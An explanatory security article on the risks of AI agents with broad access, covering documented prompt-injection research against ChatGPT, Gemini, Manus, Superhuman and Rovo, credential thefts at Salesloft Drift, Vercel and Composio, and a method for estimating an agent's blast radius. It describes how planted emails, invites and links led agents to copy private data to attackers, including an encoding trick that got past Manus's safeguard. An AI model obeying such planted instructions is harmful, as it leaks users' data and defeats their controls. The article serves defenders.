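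Users can connect ChatGPT to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. The security company Radware showed that an email could make ChatGPT's research agent add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses. Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December 2025, about three months after Radware reported it.

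An email assistant's access is even harder to reduce. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* describes a test of the assistant in Superhuman, an email program. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted message caused the assistant to copy the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical ones, into the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly. The assistant needed to read those messages to summarise them, so narrowing its mail access would have broken the feature, but it did not need to submit forms on other websites.

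### Agents that can write or run code

Some assistants need write access for only part of their work, but an attacker can use it during tasks that don't require it. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, January 2026) reports on an attack that the company Miggo Security built against Google's assistant. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked a harmless question, such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday, Gemini read the invitation, summarised the user's private meetings and saved the summary in a new calendar event, while giving the user a normal answer. In many companies' settings, the attacker could see the new event.

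Gemini could create calendar events because users also ask it to schedule meetings, but it did not need that ability to answer a question about Tuesday. Read-only calendar permission would have stopped data from leaving this way, but it would also have removed a feature that many people want. A company that uses its assistant only to look things up can choose read-only access without losing any feature it uses. Google has since fixed the flaw.

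TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs got Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail, to run disguised code. Salt Labs first sent Manus an email with a hidden prompt in plain language. Manus began to follow it, but a safeguard recognised the action as dangerous, stopped it and told the user. The researchers then tried disguising their text in various encodings and succeeded with an obscure way of writing JavaScript that uses only a handful of characters. Manus decoded the text, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran it as a program on its server. The user got a warning only after the program had run.

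Salt Labs ran only a harmless statement and stole nothing. Its test showed that an email could start code on Manus's server, but not what that code could have reached. That would depend largely on whether the server held the user's Gmail token. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

A narrower Gmail grant would not have prevented the code from running, because permission to read mail was enough for the injected text to reach the agent. It could have limited what the code did next, since a program that finds a read-only token can copy the mailbox but cannot send mail in the user's name or delete anything.

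### In through one application, out through another

ChatGPT, Copilot and Atlassian's assistant Rovo each have access to several services. An attacker who can write to one may therefore be able to get data from another, even one that accepts no input from outsiders.

Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, works across the company's own products, such as Jira and Confluence, and can also connect to Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes an attack on Rovo that Varonis Threat Labs published in August 2026. The attacker put text in a link, and when an employee clicked it, Rovo opened in the employee's session with that text already entered and no warning. Rovo could then retrieve internal material, rework it and use its own web research agent to post it on an outside site, all of which looked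 like ordinary research in the logs.

Atlassian has fixed the flaw. Varonis advises companies to disconnect integrations they don't use and to keep legal, personnel and finance material away from the assistant. Less access would have helped a lot here, even though the assistant's purpose is to search widely. Connecting Rovo to the finance department's files doesn't help a team that uses it for Jira tickets, but it might help an attacker a great deal.

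PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack in which planted text got Rovo to leak Jira tickets and Confluence documents. Unlike RovoBlast, the attack didn't need a click. It worked despite a setting that lets an organisation control Rovo's web searches, so an administrator who had used that setting might have wrongly believed it would prevent the leak.

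Check Point Research found a way to steal a user's Gmail messages through ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs code in containers isolated from each other and from the internet, but all of them could reach one internal store of software packages and attach notes to a package that the others could read. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers left instructions in these notes, then gave the victim a prompt or shared conversation that led ChatGPT to look there. ChatGPT fetched the victim's mail from Gmail and left it in notes for the attacker's session to collect, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

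Gmail received only a valid request from an approved application, which makes such an attack hard to trace. If a planted email made the support agent look up the wrong customers, the mail service would record that the agent had read one message, and the database would record some permitted lookups. An investigator would need both logs, and probably the agent's own, to connect the email to the lookups.

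The number of possible attack routes grows quickly as a company connects more services to an agent. Suppose an agent has access to five applications. Outsiders can write to two, four hold private data, and three can send data out. An attacker has 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations of entry, source and exit. If the company instead ran five separate agents with one application each, and no text passed between them, an attack would need a single application with all three properties, and at most two could have them. But no agent could then answer a question that draws on both mail and files, which is often the reason for having an assistant.

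### How much of this has happened to real victims

Nearly all of these attacks seem to come from researchers. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, Cato knows of no ReLeak victims, and Supabase says that no customer has reported a leak through its connector. Most of the research teams work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Press coverage can also present research as a real attack. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes ReLeak in its headline as a "campaign" to steal data from victims, although it was the work of Cato's researchers.

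Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, recounts how four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, found that any extension in a user's browser could fake a click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. That flaw is serious, but the pace of publication mainly shows that many people are looking for flaws, and it doesn't measure how often criminals exploit them.

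This is a good reason not to assume that every inbox already contains an attack, but a weaker reason to leave broad access in place, partly because victims might not know their data was taken. Copying a mailbox does not change it. EchoLeak left at most a broken image on the screen. Radware's first attack on ChatGPT sent the data from OpenAI's own servers, so the victim's company had no traffic on its network to inspect.

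Finding attacks that work is also getting easier. Cato's team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts for ReLeak, and criminals can do the same. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are already developing tools for injecting agents.

At least one large company has used planted prompts outside research. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud used prompts to request local data and operating instructions from AI agents. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. A business whose agent received such a prompt could have lost the same data as in a theft, even though theft was not Alibaba Cloud's motive.

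Real attackers have exploited an agent with too much power. Willison (2026) relayed reports in June that hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link them to a new email address. The assistant could take a user through the whole account recovery process, and it did so for people who didn't own the accounts. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection. The attackers planted nothing and made their request in the chat. The attack better fits the strict definition of a confused deputy, since the hackers lacked a permission that the assistant had. Better resistance to planted text would not have stopped them. The assistant should not have been able to change an account's email address until another system had confirmed the owner's identity.

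The largest loss involving a workplace AI tool did not, as far as anyone has reported, involve prompt injection either. In October 2026 thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which later froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's account, in which the attackers tricked an employee into installing malware during a fake recruitment process. They could then operate one of Binance's internal AI tools from that employee's computer, so they did not need to hide instructions in an email. They used the tool to gain control of two engineers' devices, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the theft.

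## What attackers have done with stolen agent credentials

Attackers have done far more documented damage to companies with stolen agent credentials than with planted instructions. The companies involved in three of these breaches have described them in some detail: Salesloft Drift in August 2025, Context.ai and Vercel in April 2026, and Composio in May 2026. In each case, an attacker broke into a supplier that held credentials for other people's accounts.

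### Salesloft Drift

Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and many other services, and Salesloft held OAuth tokens for these connections.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025) quotes the company's findings on how the attackers got the tokens. Between March and June 2025, they had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

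Google threat analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think they mainly wanted these credentials.

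Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, published the most detailed account by a victim. It used Salesforce to manage support cases, and Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the thief's steps from its logs:

| August 2025 (UTC) | What the thief did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with Drift's credential and listed every type of record in the account |
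| 13th, 19:33 | Looked up how Cloudflare structures its support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th, from 00:17 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Logged in from a new network address and started a bulk export of the cases |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the export job to hide it |

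The thief spent five days preparing, then copied the data in less than three and a half minutes. The export contained customers' contact details and the full text of their correspondence with Cloudflare, but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but they sometimes paste in a key or a log. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

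A read-only credential would not have prevented this, since the thief only needed to read. Permission to read support messages can be more dangerous than it sounds, because the support agent's mailbox very likely contains a few passwords that customers sent in, and anyone who copies the mailbox gets those too.

Neither Google nor Cloudflare lists the scopes on the stolen tokens. The thief's queries show that Cloudflare's token could at least list every type of record, count accounts and contacts, and export every support case in bulk. A chat agent that passes on visitors' questions presumably has to create cases and perhaps look up a few, but it probably doesn't need to export them all. As with ForcedLeak, the limit on its access would have to be set on the account it uses. Cloudflare now advises companies not to give vendors' applications administrator accounts.

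Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Google's figure may include organisations that lost nothing, and 700 could be a small share of Salesforce's customers. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* puts the loss at 1.5 billion records from about 760 Salesforce accounts. Google's report does not give a record count.

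Salesloft at first believed the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's analysts confirmed that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The analysts told Drift's customers to treat every token Drift held as potentially stolen. Elastic (2025), a search software company, found that its Salesforce data was safe but the email integration had exposed one account.

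The email tokens' narrow reach limited the damage. According to Larsen and colleagues, each token could open only the account that a customer had connected to Drift. A credential with domain-wide delegation could have opened every account in the customer's organisation.

Okta, which sells sign-in management software, lost nothing from Salesforce even though the thieves had one of its tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits a rule that allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses. Salesforce blocked the thieves when they tried the token from another address. The rule took a lot of work to set up because all of Okta's employees had to connect through a private network with known exit addresses. Okta adds that many online services don't offer such a rule. CyberScoop reports that even when it is available, many companies don't use it for API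 calls because doing so requires information from every vendor involved.

The Drift theft may also have led to another later in 2025, when attackers misused tokens held by Gainsight, another company whose applications connect to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* gives Google's estimate of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift theft, according to SecurityWeek, and the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed that secrets from that theft had let it into Gainsight. The claim is consistent with the Drift thieves' search for such secrets. But ShinyHunters may be exaggerating, and in August Google's analysts had seen no compelling evidence linking the Drift thieves to any other group.

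### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, whose agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Anyone could sign up, and at least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, did so with a work account, although Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) reports that the employee granted "Allow All" permissions in Google Workspace and that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this.

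The two companies' accounts together give the following sequence:

1. An attacker got into Context.ai's AWS environment. Context.ai noticed this in March 2026, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate and shut the product down. It did not realise until April that the attacker had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens first.
2. The attacker used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account there.
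3. Through that account, the attacker reached the employee's account on Vercel's own platform, and from there an internal Vercel environment.
4. The attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that customers had not marked as "sensitive". These variables often contain database passwords and API keys.

Neither company has explained how the attacker got from an OAuth token to control of the account in the second step. An OAuth token doesn't normally give that control. Permission to read mail can be enough if another service emails its users a sign-in link. Composio's attacker used that method a month later, but nobody has confirmed that it was used at Vercel. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), the method behind the third step is also undisclosed.

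It is also unclear which scopes "Allow All" covered, or which grant the attacker used. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found that Context.ai's browser extension came with a second grant, for reading the user's Google Drive files. According to The Hacker News (2026), OX Security believes the break-in began when the employee installed this extension. Context.ai mentions only the office product.

Sources also disagree about how the attacker got into Context.ai. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the attack to a Context.ai employee whose computer caught password-stealing malware in February 2026, probably from downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock, which sells access to data about such infections, calls this "highly probable" because it knows of no other infection at the company. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and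 cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources. Context.ai's statement contains nothing about malware, so Hudson Rock's more cautious wording is better supported.

Vercel has never said how many customers were affected. Vercel (2026) first identified a "limited subset" of customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. A seller using the name ShinyHunters offered what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million, though an analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an impostor.

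Each exposed variable could give attackers access to another service. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform. That estimate is too high because many variables are ordinary settings, but even a tenth would be a lot of keys to replace. One customer reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, OpenAI had warned them about a leaked API key that they had stored only at Vercel. Nobody has verified this report, but if it is correct, at least one stolen key was already circulating.

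The loss would have been larger without the "sensitive" setting. Vercel stores sensitive variables in a form that nobody can read back, and early in the investigation it had found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any. But customers had to turn the setting on for each variable, so it helped only those who had done so before the breach. Vercel announced soon afterward that new variables would be sensitive by default.

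The other variables were encrypted, according to Vercel's bulletin, but Vercel's systems could decrypt them, and the attacker was inside those systems. This kind of encryption protects against someone who steals a disk but does little against someone who can use the software that decrypts the data. Some accounts of the breach describe the other variables as unencrypted. Trend Micro's comparison of the two types does so, although its article also quotes Vercel's chief executive as saying that Vercel encrypts them all.

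Vercel also publishes software packages that many developers build into their own products, so an attacker who altered one could have reached far more companies than those that stored variables at Vercel. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft and others, found no tampering, and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

Neither the Drift thieves nor Vercel's attacker needed prompt injection. Salesforce and Google accepted the stolen tokens because the tokens were valid, and the chat agent and the office agents took no part in what followed. As Blasco writes, "None of this required a novel AI attack technique." AI's role was to give people a reason to grant the access. An employee who wants an agent to work across mail, files and calendar has to give it access to all three, and "Allow All" is the quickest way to do that.

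### Internal AI tools at Composio and Binance

Composio, the integration broker, used an internal agentic tool to monitor its infrastructure and report connector failures. Composio (2026) describes an attacker who tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns written by a language model, until one gave them a foothold in this tool. From there they gained greater access to the automated systems that repair broken connectors. They then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs its tools, and could then run any code there.

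Composio doesn't explain how the attacker took control of the monitoring tool. The attacker could have used prompt injection, since a tool that reads error reports may well read text from outside, or exploited an ordinary software flaw. Either way, the tool was a useful target because software that repairs connectors automatically has to be able to change them, so an attacker who controls it can change them too.

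The attacker obtained credentials for 5,001 GitHub connections and 12 Gmail connections. No other service on Composio's list had more than five, and many of those entries were Composio's own test accounts. The list totals 5,042 connections, which Composio says is about 0.3 per cent of its active connections, implying that it has roughly 1.7 million. Composio doesn't explain why the attacker got so few, or why nearly all were for GitHub.

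Separately, a cache that the attacker "likely had access to" held 5,241 API keys that customers used to call Composio. One of these keys could matter more than a single GitHub connection, because Composio's API could return the access tokens of a customer's connected accounts if the customer had turned off a setting that hid them. Anyone with that customer's key could presumably have collected those tokens. After the breach, Composio changed the API so that it always hides them.

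In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) adds the number of GitHub connections to the number of API keys to get "10,242 doors" and writes that the attackers took all of the keys. Composio's bulletin confirms that the 5,001 GitHub connections leaked, but says only that the keys in the cache were at higher risk. The total also counts a connection, which belongs to one account, the same as a key, which may cover many.

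Kapoor, writing for the company Material Security, also gives a different account of how the attack began. In it, the attacker first stole one Composio employee's Gmail token, then used it to read a "magic link" (a one-time sign-in link sent by email) and sign in to the monitoring tool. Kapoor cites Composio's disclosure, but Composio attributes the foothold to the attacker's probing. The Gmail tokens appear in a separate notice, which concerns more than one employee and sign-ins to "auxiliary systems".

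Composio writes that the attacker abused the Gmail route from its staging system, which suggests that they were already inside. The bulletin doesn't give the order of the two events, so Kapoor's version remains possible, but I would give more weight to Composio's because the company had the logs. The order matters to defenders because a narrower grant on one employee's mailbox might have prevented the whole breach if the Gmail token came first, but would have closed only one of the attacker's routes if it came later.

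One of the stolen GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code. Composio feared that the attacker would study the code for more weaknesses, so it took its dashboard offline while it rewrote parts of the code to make them harder to understand.

What happened to customers' data is largely unknown. Composio advised those affected to check their GitHub activity over about eight hours on 21 May, but in its last update, on 27 May, it still did not describe what the attacker had read. Hyperagent, whose users' GitHub tokens were among those exposed, had no confirmation that anyone had misused them. Mintlify used Composio for its Slack agent and workflow product but ran its own GitHub and GitLab connections, so the breach did not expose them (Mintlify, 2026).

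An internal AI tool also helped the Binance thieves in October 2026, but very little is known about how. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes Binance's initial report, which lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques without describing what the tool did or what it had permission to do. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions "a flaw" in the tool, but quotes nothing from Binance that describes one. It also says the thieves used the tool to take over two engineers' wallets, whereas Help Net Security and The Block (2026) describe control of the engineers' computers. Much of the rest of the attack needed no AI. The thieves got in through a fake job interview and malware, then found a token on one engineer's computer that allowed them to deploy software on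 Binance's systems. The token would have been just as useful if they had reached the computer some other way. They used it to run a script that reached the transaction-signing service, and had that service give them partial control of a wallet.

### How theft differs from injection

Someone who steals an agent's credential can use all of its permissions, while a prompt-injected agent can do only what its tools allow. The thief can also write their own software to use the credential. A chat agent probably has no tool for exporting every support case at once, but the thief at Cloudflare could use Salesforce's bulk export because Salesforce offered it and the credential permitted it.

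A stolen token also tends to give an attacker access for longer than a planted email does. The email works only while an agent is processing it, unless the agent stores the instructions and reads them again. The token works until it expires or someone revokes it, and a thief with a refresh token and whatever the service requires to use it can keep access for a long time. The Drift thieves had access for at least ten days. At Cloudflare they could stop for almost two days and come back, which gave them time to learn how the company organised its data before they took it in bulk.

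Context.ai closed its product in March, which stopped its own agents from using the tokens, but a thief with a copy of one could still present it to Google.

The number of victims depends on where the attacker gets in. An injected email usually affects one agent at one company, and the attacker has to reach each further victim separately. A single break-in at a supplier's token store can give an attacker access to many companies. Injection can also affect many companies, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of addresses, and a flaw like EchoLeak would have worked against any company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Microsoft protected all those companies at once by fixing the flaw, whereas stolen tokens have to be cancelled at every service that accepts them.

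Injection is easier for attackers than stealing credentials, because anyone can write to a support address. The Drift thieves had to get through two of Salesloft's systems to reach customers' tokens, and they were in its GitHub account months before they used one. A small company with an ordinary customer list might therefore see many more attempts at injection than at theft, and most of its risk from theft will come through suppliers that attackers chose for other reasons.

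A prompt injection that exposes a key can lead to theft. This would be especially serious at a credential broker, where an internal agent may have access to the systems that hold thousands of customers' credentials. It is unclear from Composio's bulletin whether something like this happened there.

### Why brokers concentrate risk

Salesloft, Context.ai and Composio were worth attacking because each stored credentials for many accounts in one place. Only Composio was strictly an integration broker. Salesloft and Context.ai held tokens so that their own products could work.

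Sharing a credential broker can make it far more likely that many companies lose their credentials at once, even if the average number of losses stays the same. Suppose 1,000 companies each store their own agent's credentials, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing them in a given year. On average, 10 companies a year will lose them, and the chance that all 1,000 do so in the same year is practically zero. If all 1,000 instead use one broker with a 1 per cent chance of a complete breach each year, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 lose their credentials together, on average once every 100 years.

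So concentrating credentials at a broker makes any one company more likely to be hit only if the broker is more likely to suffer a breach than the company would have been. There are reasons to expect this. A break-in at the broker gives the attacker 1,000 sets of credentials instead of one, so it is worth far more effort. Blasco adds that AI platforms hold many grants with broad scopes and are often young companies without mature security.

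The counterargument is that small companies are bad at storing keys. The support team in the running example has a copy of its database key in an old, unmaintained setup script. A broker can employ staff solely to protect credentials, and it can revoke many tokens at once when something goes wrong. A careful broker could well have less than a 1 per cent chance of a breach, while a careless customer might have a much higher one. The three breaches can't show whether keys are safer with a broker, because small companies that leak their own keys rarely make the news.

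Losing everything at once would be worse than the same losses spread over many years, even if both were equally likely. Companies hold credentials for each other, so one victim's data can help the thief attack the next. Cloudflare's support cases contained its customers' tokens, and Gainsight may have been both a victim of the first theft and the way into the second. Composio's customers all had to replace their keys within about two days, while Composio's staff were investigating the breach.

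The chain of suppliers can also be long. Context.ai's agents acted in other applications through "another 3rd-party service", which the company does not name. The Vercel employee who chose "Allow All" was therefore relying on at least two companies. Vercel's customers were also relying on both, though most had probably never heard of either. They could not have found Context.ai by reviewing their own suppliers, because the connection ran through one employee at Vercel.

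A company that uses a broker for convenience can still choose which credentials to give it. Mintlify let Composio handle some connections but kept the ones to customers' code itself, which made a large difference because 99 per cent of the connections leaked in the breach were for GitHub. In return, Mintlify has to build, maintain and protect those code connections itself. For the support agent, it might be reasonable to let a broker hold a credential that can only read the refund policy, but storing the key to the whole customer database alongside 1.7 million other connections would be much worse.

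## Estimating the damage one agent could do

A company can estimate an agent's blast radius before anyone attacks it, by answering five questions:

1. What could an attacker read?
2. What could the attacker change or delete?
3. Which of these effects would be permanent?
4. Whom could the attacker contact in the company's name?
5. What could the attacker reach next?

The inventory lists the agent's credentials, and the services' permission tables show which operations those credentials allow. The administrator then counts the messages, files, records and repositories that each operation can reach. This count is worth doing twice, once for everything the credentials allow and once for only what the agent can do with its tools.

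### What an attacker could read, change and send

The count of items the agent can read should include mail and documents as well as customer records. According to a summary of Verizon's 2026 breach report by Kiteworks, a security company, thieves took internal material such as emails, plans and reports in 67 per cent of breaches, more often than any other type of data. They took personal data in 23 per cent.

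Write access is easy to underestimate when the task only involves reading. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses a classic GitHub token with the `repo` scope. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs two tools, both read-only.

Some deletions can be undone for a limited time. Gmail users can recover a deleted message from the trash for 30 days, and administrators then have another 25 days to restore it, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Administrators can also restore Drive files for 25 days after the files leave the trash, but the user has to share them again, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*.

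A credential with Gmail's full scope can delete messages without moving them to the trash. *Method*, Google's reference page for deleting a message, describes this deletion as immediate and impossible to undo. According to Muhammad's *Gmail API batchDelete*, one request can erase 1,000 messages, so an attacker could delete 40,000 emails with 40 requests. Administrators relying on the 25-day window should test whether it covers messages deleted this way.

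A company can restore a deleted file, but it cannot take back stolen data or an email that a customer has already read.

The people an attacker could contact through an agent depend on whether it can both send mail and read the customer database. With both permissions, the attacker can use the company's address to email customers who trust it. Sophos (2026), a security company, found that most of its smaller investigations involved compromised Microsoft 365 accounts, with attackers trying to send phishing emails under organisations' trusted names.

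### Following credentials to other systems

An attacker who finds a password in a file can open another system with it and search there too. An administrator can trace this in advance:

1. List the credentials that the agent holds or can read.
2. Search everything they open for further credentials. Include any that they allow an attacker to create or reset.
3. Add the footprints of the new credentials to the total.
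4. Search what the new credentials open, and continue until a search finds nothing new.

If Cₖ is the set of credentials after k rounds, and N(Cₖ) is the set of credentials they expose, each round gives

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ N(Cₖ)

The process must end because the number of credentials is finite. The blast radius is everything the final set permits. *SoK* (2025) describes a similar approach in which researchers draw permissions as a graph and count every resource a user or program can reach through it.

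Suppose the support agent can read a setup guide containing the password for a test server. A file on that server contains a key to the company's cloud storage, which holds payroll backups. The first round finds the password, the second finds the key, and the third finds no more credentials. An estimate that covered only the agent's own mail, files and customer records would miss the payroll backups.

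Attackers test the credentials they find. On 9 August 2025, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the Drift thief used TruffleHog, an open-source scanner for secrets, to test a customer's Cloudflare token. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where it came from, though it may have come from another victim of the Drift theft.

Write access can also expose credentials that do not appear in any readable file. In September 2025, attackers used 327 GitHub accounts to add automated workflows to 817 repositories. GitGuardian (2025), which sells software for finding leaked keys, reports that these workflows collected 3,325 stored secrets, about four per repository. The attackers had first read the existing workflows to learn the secrets' names, so four is probably too high for an ordinary repository. If an agent's token can change workflows, the administrator should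 list the secrets those workflows use as well as any in the code.

The credentials an attacker finds often give broad access themselves. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), 95 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens examined gave full access to repositories. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) describes an application whose secret was in a JavaScript file that any visitor to the website could read. Because the application had excessive permissions, anyone with the secret could perform operations on every user's account.

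A single credential at a supplier can give access to even more systems. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's researchers found at Smithery.ai, which hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed an overprivileged token that let its holder run code on more than 3,000 servers and reach thousands of customers' keys.

### How many secrets workspace data contains

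An administrator can scan the agent's reachable data for credentials, and a scan is better than any published average. Before the scan, the available figures give a rough idea of what to expect. GitGuardian measured how many places in its customers' workspaces contained at least one secret:

| Place | Share with at least one secret | Data from |
|---|---|---|
| Slack channels | 2.4% | 2024 |
| Confluence spaces | 0.5% | 2024 |
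| Jira tickets, or possibly projects | 6.1% | 2024 |
| Internal code repositories | 32.2% | 2025 |

One leaked key is enough to count a Slack channel that may contain thousands of messages, so these figures are not rates per message. The Jira figure is ambiguous. GitGuardian (2025) announced it as a share of tickets, but in the full report's table it appears beside an average of 150 projects per customer, and the Slack and Confluence figures refer to channels and spaces. A share of projects would therefore make more sense, and would imply far fewer secrets.

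Searching only the code would miss many leaked credentials. In 2025, 28 per cent of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. It rated 56.7 per cent of those as critical, compared with 43.7 per cent of incidents found only in code.

Not every secret still works. GitGuardian also analysed data that malware had stolen from 6,943 machines and found that at least 3,760 of the 33,185 different secrets (about 11 per cent) were valid. Nightfall AI, another security company, found that 35 per cent of the API keys it detected in workplace applications were active. Both companies sell tools that find secrets, and their customers may not be typical. Automatic checks can also miss working credentials because many services offer no easy way to test them.

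Support data probably contains more secrets than most other data. GitGuardian explains that support staff paste credentials into tickets to reproduce bugs or help customers. Cloudflare found 104 tokens in its stolen support cases, but it doesn't say how many cases there were, so the rate is unknown. It was also looking for its own tokens, so the count may leave out other companies' passwords.

### A worked example

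The following figures are invented. The support agent's company has 200 employees. It recently connected the agent to GitHub so the agent could add customers' bug reports to one repository's issues, but the administrator used a classic token, which can't be limited to a single repository. The agent's credentials now cover 40,000 emails, 12,000 files, 150,000 customer records and 80 code repositories.

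The task needs much less access: a support mailbox of 2,000 messages, 200 documents, lookups of one customer at a time, and the issues in one repository. Assume one live credential per 10,000 messages and files, a limit of 50 database lookups a day, and an attacker who goes unnoticed for ten days.

| | Broad access | Access the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 40,000 emails, 12,000 files, 150,000 customer records, code in 80 repositories | 2,000 messages, 200 documents, 500 customer records, one repository's issues |
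| Change or delete | All of these | Labels and folders in one mailbox, one repository's issues |
| Permanent effects | Theft of any of this data, emails sent, mail deleted without the trash | Theft of the smaller set of data |
| Contact in the company's name | 150,000 customers and 200 employees | People who read one repository's issues |
| Live credentials in mail and files | About 5 | About 0.2 |

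At a rate of one credential per 10,000 messages and files, the broad access covers 52,000 items and an expected 5.2 credentials. The narrow access covers 2,200 items and an expected 0.22 credentials, so most mailboxes of this size would contain none, but some would contain one or more.

The right-hand column shows the access the job requires, but a service may not offer a credential limited to that access. In Gmail, for example, the scope for labelling messages also allows sending them, so someone who stole a credential with that scope could still email customers.

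The table leaves out credentials in code. If 32.2 per cent of the 80 repositories (about 26) contain one secret each, and 11 to 35 per cent of those secrets are live, the code would add three to nine live credentials. The GitHub token could therefore expose as many credentials as all the mail and files combined, even though the agent only has to write bug reports.

### Changing the assumptions

The rate of one live credential per 10,000 items is a guess, so it helps to try other rates. If the credentials are scattered independently, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of credentials found.

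| Live credentials per 10,000 items | Expected, broad | Expected, narrow | Chance of at least one, broad | Chance of at least one, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.022 | 41% | 2% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.22 | 99% | 20% |
| 10 | 52 | 2.2 | Nearly 100% | 89% |

Broad access exposes about 24 times as many credentials as narrow access in every row, so the company can be fairly confident that narrowing access helps, even without knowing the true rate. It is harder to judge whether narrow access is safe enough, because the chance that it exposes at least one credential ranges from 2 to 89 per cent.

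The factor of 24 depends on secrets being spread evenly. If the support mailbox instead had ten times as many per message as everything else, the narrow access would expose about 2 live credentials and the broad access about 7, only three and a half times as many. If GitGuardian's 6.1 per cent does refer to tickets, and support mail is similar, 122 of the 2,000 messages would contain a secret. If 11 per cent of those were live, the narrow access would expose 13 or 14 credentials instead of 0.2. A company in that position would gain more from removing customers' passwords from the mailbox than from adjusting the agent's access to files.

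The credentials in the table are also only those from the first round. If each one leads on average to m new ones, the expected total from the broad access is

5.2 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 5.2 ÷ (1 − m), when m is less than 1

With m = 0.5, the total doubles to 10.4. If m is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and an attacker might continue until no systems are left to open. A company's value of m depends mainly on how often its staff leave keys in files, and the only way to find it is to trace some of those keys.

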